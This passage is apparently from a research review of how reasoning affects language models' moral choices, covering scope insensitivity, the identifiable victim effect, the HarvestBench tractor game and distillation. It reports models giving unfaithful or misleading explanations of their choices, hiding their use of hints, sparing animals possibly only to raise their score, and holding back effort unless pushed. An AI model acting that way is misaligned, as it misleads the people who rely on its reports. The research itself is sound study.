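On this view, scope insensitivity in spending resembles anchoring, with the customary sum as the anchor, and Kraishan found that anchoring persisted with additional thinking. Consistent with this, Raiyan's standard step-by-step prompt did not raise gifts to statistical victims. Reasoning might help more in government decisions, where a model can recall an official value for one life and multiply. An experimenter could test this by stating the value of one life, k, in the prompt and varying the number of lives, N, in both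 direct and reasoning modes. If the elasticity rises towards 1, the model lacked a value for each life. If it stays near 0, the model is giving the number too little weight.

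## Whether conclusions reached by reasoning carry over to quick choices and actions

Reasoning during a conversation does not change a model's weights. If a model works out that one disaster is a hundred times worse than another, it starts its next conversation without that conclusion unless somebody puts it in the prompt or trains the model on it. A person who reached the same conclusion may remember it the next day.

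A reasoned conclusion could still carry over to other situations in several ways, and each needs its own test:

- The model may give the same answer in direct mode as in reasoning mode.
- A model that can describe a bias may avoid it when it makes a choice.
- A model that states a preference may act on it.
- A developer may train a model on its own reasoned answers until it gives them without reasoning.

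### The same question with reasoning on and off

*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) gave five models the same 100 moral scenarios with reasoning on and off. The scenarios include trolley problems, questions of loyalty and authority, and policy disputes such as pandemic triage. Each model answered three times in each mode, and Madur compared the majority verdicts. The models also labeled the ethical framework behind each answer, such as utilitarian or deontological.

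| Model | Average reasoning tokens | Verdict changed | Framework label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

The modes gave the same verdict at least 91 per cent of the time. Claude's stability is weak evidence, because 33 tokens of reasoning is only a sentence or two. Gemini's comparison is between minimal and low reasoning, because its reasoning can't be turned off completely. Some of the changes may also be noise, since even within one mode the three verdicts differed on up to seven of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model.

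In 79 of the scenarios, all five models already agreed in direct mode, so there was probably little for reasoning to change. On the other 21, an average of 5.4 of the ten possible pairs of models agreed in direct mode and 6.7 in reasoning mode. Madur cautions that this rise (p = .026) is not significant after correction for the number of tests. These are also the scenarios on which the quick answers happened to differ, so agreement would probably have risen a little even if the models had answered quickly again.

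The benchmark varies the wording of some scenarios and the demographic details of others, but it doesn't systematically vary the number of lives. Yes-or-no verdicts would also be a poor test of whether numerical sensitivity carries over. For example, a model's spending limit in direct mode might be $110 million to save either 2,000 or 200,000 people, while in reasoning mode it might be $150 million for the smaller group and $5 billion for the larger. Its verdict on spending $100 million would be yes for both groups in both modes, even though the elasticity is 0 in direct mode and about 0.76 in reasoning mode.

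The effect of thinking can also vary widely between models. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) tests seven model families, with thinking on and off, on decisions about which patient to treat. On average, the models left the decision to chance 88.0 per cent of the time with thinking on and 81.5 per cent with it off. Most of this change came from two models. DeepSeek-v4-Pro picked the patient labelled A 32.8 per cent of the time without thinking and 1.7 per cent with it, and GPT-5.4-mini's rate fell from 58.9 to 46.1 per cent. The other five picked Patient A at most 5 per cent of the time in either mode. Those five were therefore about as impartial when they answered quickly as when they reasoned first, while DeepSeek was less impartial when it answered quickly.

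Kamm and Scanlon would recommend tossing a coin between two patients, so these results may look like moral improvement. But a model that also tossed a coin between one patient and five would be ignoring numbers altogether, as Taurek does. An experimenter would have to vary the number of patients on each side to find out whether thinking makes models more likely to do this.

The modes can differ much more when a test concentrates on conflicts between principles. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) measures how often models put protecting a particular subject ahead of the overall consequences. It gave each model the same 285 prompts four times at different thinking settings. MiniMax M3 put protection first 44.2 per cent of the time with thinking disabled, 46.3 per cent on the low setting and 5.1 per cent when it could choose how much to think. A developer who tested only the last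 setting would badly misjudge how the model behaves when it answers without thinking.

More thinking did not always have this effect. GPT-5.6 Sol put the subject first more often on its highest thinking setting than on the one below, and Claude Sonnet hardly changed. When MiniMax answered directly, it made the same kind of choice all four times on only 25 per cent of the prompts, compared with 84 per cent when it set its own amount of thinking. It may therefore have no single quick answer to compare with its reasoned one. The experiment varied the amount of thinking but kept the prompts fixed, so it can't show whether thinking made the choices depend more on numbers.

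### Knowing about the bias

In Experiment 2, Raiyan tested whether models that know about the identifiable victim effect avoid it. Half of the 3,798 trials began with a version of the Baby Jessica lesson that Small and colleagues gave people. The experiment varied whether models received the lesson and whether the victim was named, but not the number of victims or the amount of reasoning.

Raiyan reports that 94.5 per cent "correctly identified and defined" the effect. But the lesson left the average gift to the named child unchanged and cut the average gift to the statistical victims by 18 cents, so the gap in the child's favour grew from 36 cents to 54 cents. Raiyan calls this a "Bias Blind Spot", in which a model can describe the bias but still shows it in its decisions.

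The test of knowledge was easier than this makes it sound. The prompt named the effect and asked whether the model was aware of it, "yes" or "no". It left space to explain whether that awareness had influenced the donation, but did not ask for a definition, so a model that tends to answer yes could pass with little knowledge of the effect. The question also came after the donation question, though Raiyan describes the models as answering it "in isolation". If both questions were in the same prompt, as the appendix suggests, even the models that weren't given the lesson had read the effect's name before they donated.

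The models' result is nearly the opposite of the human one, although Raiyan describes it as a close replication. In people, the lesson halved gifts to the girl and left gifts to the statistical victims about the same, which closed the gap between them. In the models, gifts to the statistical victims fell, which widened the gap. Total giving fell in both cases.

The models may simply have been following the instruction to answer "as a person would". The lesson described how people respond strongly to a specific person and weakly to statistics, so a good imitator would give the statistical victims less. The lesson included no statement that this difference is a mistake or that donors should avoid it. Raiyan's adviser prompt would again be a fairer test of the models' own judgment.

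The lesson did make one model, GPT-OSS-20B, more even-handed. It gave less to the named child (d = 0.59) but no less to the statistical victims. Knowledge of the bias can therefore change a model's choice, though here it only lowered a gift, as it does in people.

### What a thousand lives do for an essay

Mazeika and colleagues measured models' preferences by having them choose between outcomes. These preferences seem to matter most if they influence what a model does in other tasks, and Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether they do in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*. They first had seven models choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people from various countries or religions, and fitted utilities to the choices as Mazeika and colleagues had.

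They then gave the models ordinary writing tasks: essays, grant proposal abstracts, reports on technical failures, and translations from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that if the model's text won, a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome. One version promised an outcome from the top third of that model's ranking, and the other promised one from the bottom third. Three other language models compared the two texts without seeing the promised outcomes.

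Preferred outcomes did not reliably act as incentives for better writing, either overall or in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Just over half of the comparisons were ties, and the writing done for preferred outcomes won 51.2% of the rest (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%).

The models were able to write better. When the prompt stressed that the competition was important and that they needed to do well, their texts won 76.8 per cent of the time. A model told it was "world-class" at the task beat the same model told it was "skilled" 61.2 per cent of the time. The promised outcome could also affect the writing if it was bad enough. Texts written to win funding for a harmful cause won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with texts from a prompt that promised nothing.

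The number of lives affected the models' choices. Within each religion, country or species, the fitted utilities rose with the number saved, with an average rank correlation of 0.9998. For DeepSeek V3.2, going from one Christian saved to 1,000 raised the utility from −2.57 to +2.49, nearly the full range of its scale for religions. Yet the models did not write better when they were offered the chance to save 1,000 people than when they were in a competition with nothing at stake.

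The rank correlation shows that more lives count for more, but not how much more. The writing test did not isolate the effect of numbers, because the two outcomes in a pair could differ in who was saved as well as how many. Zhou and Ackerman separately examined whether larger differences in utility had larger effects and found no reliable trend.

They also repeated the essay task with reasoning turned on, and the preferred outcomes still made no difference. This counts against the idea that the models only needed time to consider the stakes. But the models may never have considered the sponsor's promise while reasoning about how to write the essay, especially since the prompt told them to "focus solely on the essay topic".

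It is also unclear whether the models ought to have tried harder. We would not want a surgeon to operate more carefully on a bus driver because she has 40 passengers waiting. A model might reasonably try to write well whatever the prize, or discount the promise because the sponsor may not exist. The models improved when explicitly asked for effort, so they weren't already doing their best, but such a request, unlike a promised donation, specifies what kind of text the user wants.

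Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these preferences are not desires that motivate a model, so apparently misaligned preferences are "not necessarily a safety concern". The evidence supports this for the effort models put into writing, but it is less reassuring about decisions that directly concern people's lives. Zhou and Ackerman cite a study by Slama and colleagues, which found that models' preferences matched the donation advice they gave and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. A model that undervalues large numbers of people could therefore still give bad advice about a famine, even if the prospect of a famine did not affect the quality of its essays.

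### Animals in the path of a tractor

Brazilek and colleagues designed HarvestBench, a game in which a model drives a tractor to bring in a harvest and faces moral choices along the way. When an animal blocks the route, the tractor stops. The model can then drive over the animal without using extra fuel, swerve around it (usually using two units of fuel), or take a much longer route. The prompt states how much fuel each option uses, and almost every model avoided rocks that would damage the tractor, so the models understood the choice.

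The moral briefing adds a third criterion for scoring the crew, "whether you conduct yourself as a moral agent", but doesn't mention animals. The neutral briefing leaves out that criterion but still tells the model to act as though the shift were real. In five of the six reasoning models that could be compared, the moral briefing cut the share of animals driven over from at least 84 per cent to under 6 per cent. In the sixth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, it fell only from 100 to 39 per cent.

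Brazilek and colleagues then turned reasoning off in two of the models. The table gives the percentage of encounters in which the model drove over the animal.

| Model and briefing | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, moral | 4.5% | 94.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, neutral | 98.4% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5 mini, moral | 5.4% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5 mini, neutral | 91.0% | 98.3% |

Haiku spared nearly all the animals when it both received the moral briefing and reasoned, but either one alone had little effect. Its chains of thought suggest why. When a pig blocked the road and the briefing mentioned morality, Haiku wrote that the pig was "a living creature" and that a moral agent would avoid harming it. At the same place with the neutral briefing, it reasoned only about the tractor and wrote that the pig was "just an obstacle that gets flattened for free".

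This is a serious reason to doubt that reasoning-trained models will attend to numbers without being told to. If a model reasons only about the goals in its prompt, more reasoning may make it better at harvesting corn without leading it to consider who is affected. The conclusion that pigs matter, reached through reasoning, also did not carry over to Haiku's quick choices, even though Haiku still had the moral briefing.

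Models could also steal a neighbour's corn, and the same moral instruction didn't significantly change how much they took. Brazilek and colleagues suggest the effects differ because of how the game presents each choice. The game stops for a decision about what to do with an animal, but lists the neighbour's crops among other possible destinations. The comparison isn't perfect, since the neighbour's field is closer and a driver who goes there meets fewer animals. But it fits the idea that a moral instruction works mainly when the prompt presents a choice as a decision about harm.

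How often the models spared animals also depended on the rest of the instructions. The briefing contained four points about how to drive, including that the tractor flattens most things without penalty. Removing them cut the share of animals that Gemini drove over from 39 to about 4 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 5's from 18 to about 3 per cent. Replacing them with a passage of the same length about matters such as the weather did not raise the shares again, so the length of the prompt wasn't the cause.

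The models may have spared the animals only to improve their score. The reasoning that Brazilek and colleagues quote starts from the scored criterion rather than the animal. When they explicitly told two Claude models that the treatment of animals would be scored, both drove over fewer than 1 per cent of the animals. Whatever the motive, the models behaved much better when their instructions gave them a reason to think about harm.

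HarvestBench varied how much fuel it took to swerve around animals, but not how many animals swerving would save. As the fuel needed rose from one unit to eight, the share of animals that Sonnet 5 drove over rose from 17 to 39 per cent. Models can therefore respond to a quantity while acting, at least when it is the amount of something they would give up and the prompt states it next to the choice.

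### Whether the chain of thought causes the choice

A chain of thought might produce the model's answer, or it might justify an answer the model would have given anyway. Turning reasoning on had a large effect in HarvestBench, which shows that reasoning can change a choice. This doesn't show that the reasons in the text caused the change, because generating the text also gives the model more computation before it answers.

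*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) tests whether the content of reasoning has an effect apart from its length. It studies cases in which a model under pressure chooses an action that it judges morally wrong. Before choosing, the model either reasoned about what was at stake or restated the situation in detail without evaluating it, with a limit of 512 tokens in both cases.

In both models whose choices differed from their own judgments, reasoning about the stakes moved the choice back towards the judgment and left it closer than the restatement did. In OLMo-3, an open model, the restatement raised the probability of the condemned action by 0.034, while reasoning about the stakes left it 0.112 lower than the restatement did. In the other model the difference was 0.320, and even 64 tokens of moral reasoning had a substantial effect. Extra text alone can't explain these differences, so what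 the model wrote about must have mattered.

Part of the effect may have come from reminding the model of the moral norm. In OLMo-3, naming the norm accounted for about a third of the reduction that reasoning achieved (confidence interval 18 to 64 per cent). Reasoning also made the condemned action less likely when there was no pressure, so it did more than help the model resist pressure. The instruction told the model to consider the stakes, unlike the neutral briefing in HarvestBench.

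*When Protection Overrides Consequences* intervenes on the chain of thought more directly, by inserting content about prioritizing protection and measuring its effect on the action. This is valuable because it changes the reasoning without changing the question. But content that strongly affects the action when inserted may be rare in the reasoning models write themselves, which could explain why more thinking did not generally lead them to put protection first.

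A chain of thought can influence an answer and still give a misleading account of it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) reported that models often used a hint hidden in a question without mentioning it in their reasoning. Similarly, a model responding to a charity appeal might write about cost-effectiveness but suggest a larger donation because the appeal names a child.

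Explanations given after a choice deserve even less trust. HarvestBench required models to give their choice first, followed by an optional message to the crew. GPT-5.6 Terra drove over only three animals, all boars, and one of its messages described the boar as "safe to pass per briefing". The briefing said only that the tractor would be unharmed. Samway and colleagues also found that models gave different kinds of reasons before a choice than after it.

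Madur found that turning reasoning on changed models' ethical framework labels more often than their verdicts, and takes this to mean that reasoning more often relabels the rationale than changes the decision. That may be true, but labels had more room to change because models chose from six labels and only two verdicts. Labels also varied more than verdicts when the same request was repeated, changing on 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios, and a check of the wording in the models' reasoning did not consistently support them. A model that switches to the utilitarian label after reasoning has therefore not necessarily become more sensitive to numbers.

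An experimenter could test whether a model uses the number of lives in its reasoning by editing that number. For example, a model might read an appeal about 200,000 victims, write that number in its chain of thought and recommend $150 million. The experimenter then changes the number in the chain to 2,000, leaves the appeal unchanged, and lets the model finish. If the recommendation stays at $150 million, the model was probably not using the written number. If it falls, the written number affects the answer, though the model might also be reacting to the contradiction between the appeal and its own text.

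### Training reasoned answers into direct mode

Developers can try to make reasoned conclusions permanent through a form of distillation. They have the model reason about many questions, then train it to give the same final answers without the reasoning. This training changes the network itself, so the effect can last into new conversations.

In *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (2024), Yu and colleagues tested whether a model could be trained to give the answers it had reached by reasoning without writing out the reasoning. They had no correct answers to train on, so they sampled several reasoned answers to each question and kept those that were consistent. The method worked for some kinds of reasoning, including a procedure that removes biased or irrelevant material from a question before answering it. It worked poorly for multi-step math problems, presumably because the model still needed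 to write out the intermediate results.

Those results give some reason to expect that distillation could reduce scope insensitivity. If the main problem is that the model gives the number too little weight, as the results on other biases suggest, training might change that weight. But if each budget requires a long calculation, the trained model may only learn to guess sums that look right.

The DeepSeek-trained Llama models in the study by Samway and colleagues learned to imitate the text of R1's reasoning. They therefore still reason before they answer, so their results don't show what they would do without reasoning first.

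Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a training method from 2022, comes closer to distilling moral judgment. In its first stage, a model criticises its own responses to harmful requests according to written principles and rewrites them. Anthropic then trains the model on the rewritten responses without the criticism. The model learns to respond less harmfully without first criticising a draft, but this work didn't test whether its responses depend on how many people are at risk. It is unclear whether anyone has tried to distil reasoned judgments about numbers of lives.

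Successful distillation would raise a model's elasticity in direct mode to roughly what it had been in reasoning mode. To check that the model had learned more than a list of answers, an experimenter could train it on earthquakes with 500, 5,000 and 50,000 victims and then ask about a flood with 200,000. Testing the model in a task where it can act would also be useful, because the models that Zhou and Ackerman tested ranked larger rescues higher but did not work differently for them.

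Distillation copies a model's conclusions whether they are good or bad. Raiyan's standard step-by-step prompt made models more partial to the named child on average, so training them on the answers they gave under it would probably make their quick donations more partial too. Keeping only consistent answers wouldn't help, because a model can be consistently partial, as LLaMA 3 70B Instruct was under that prompt.
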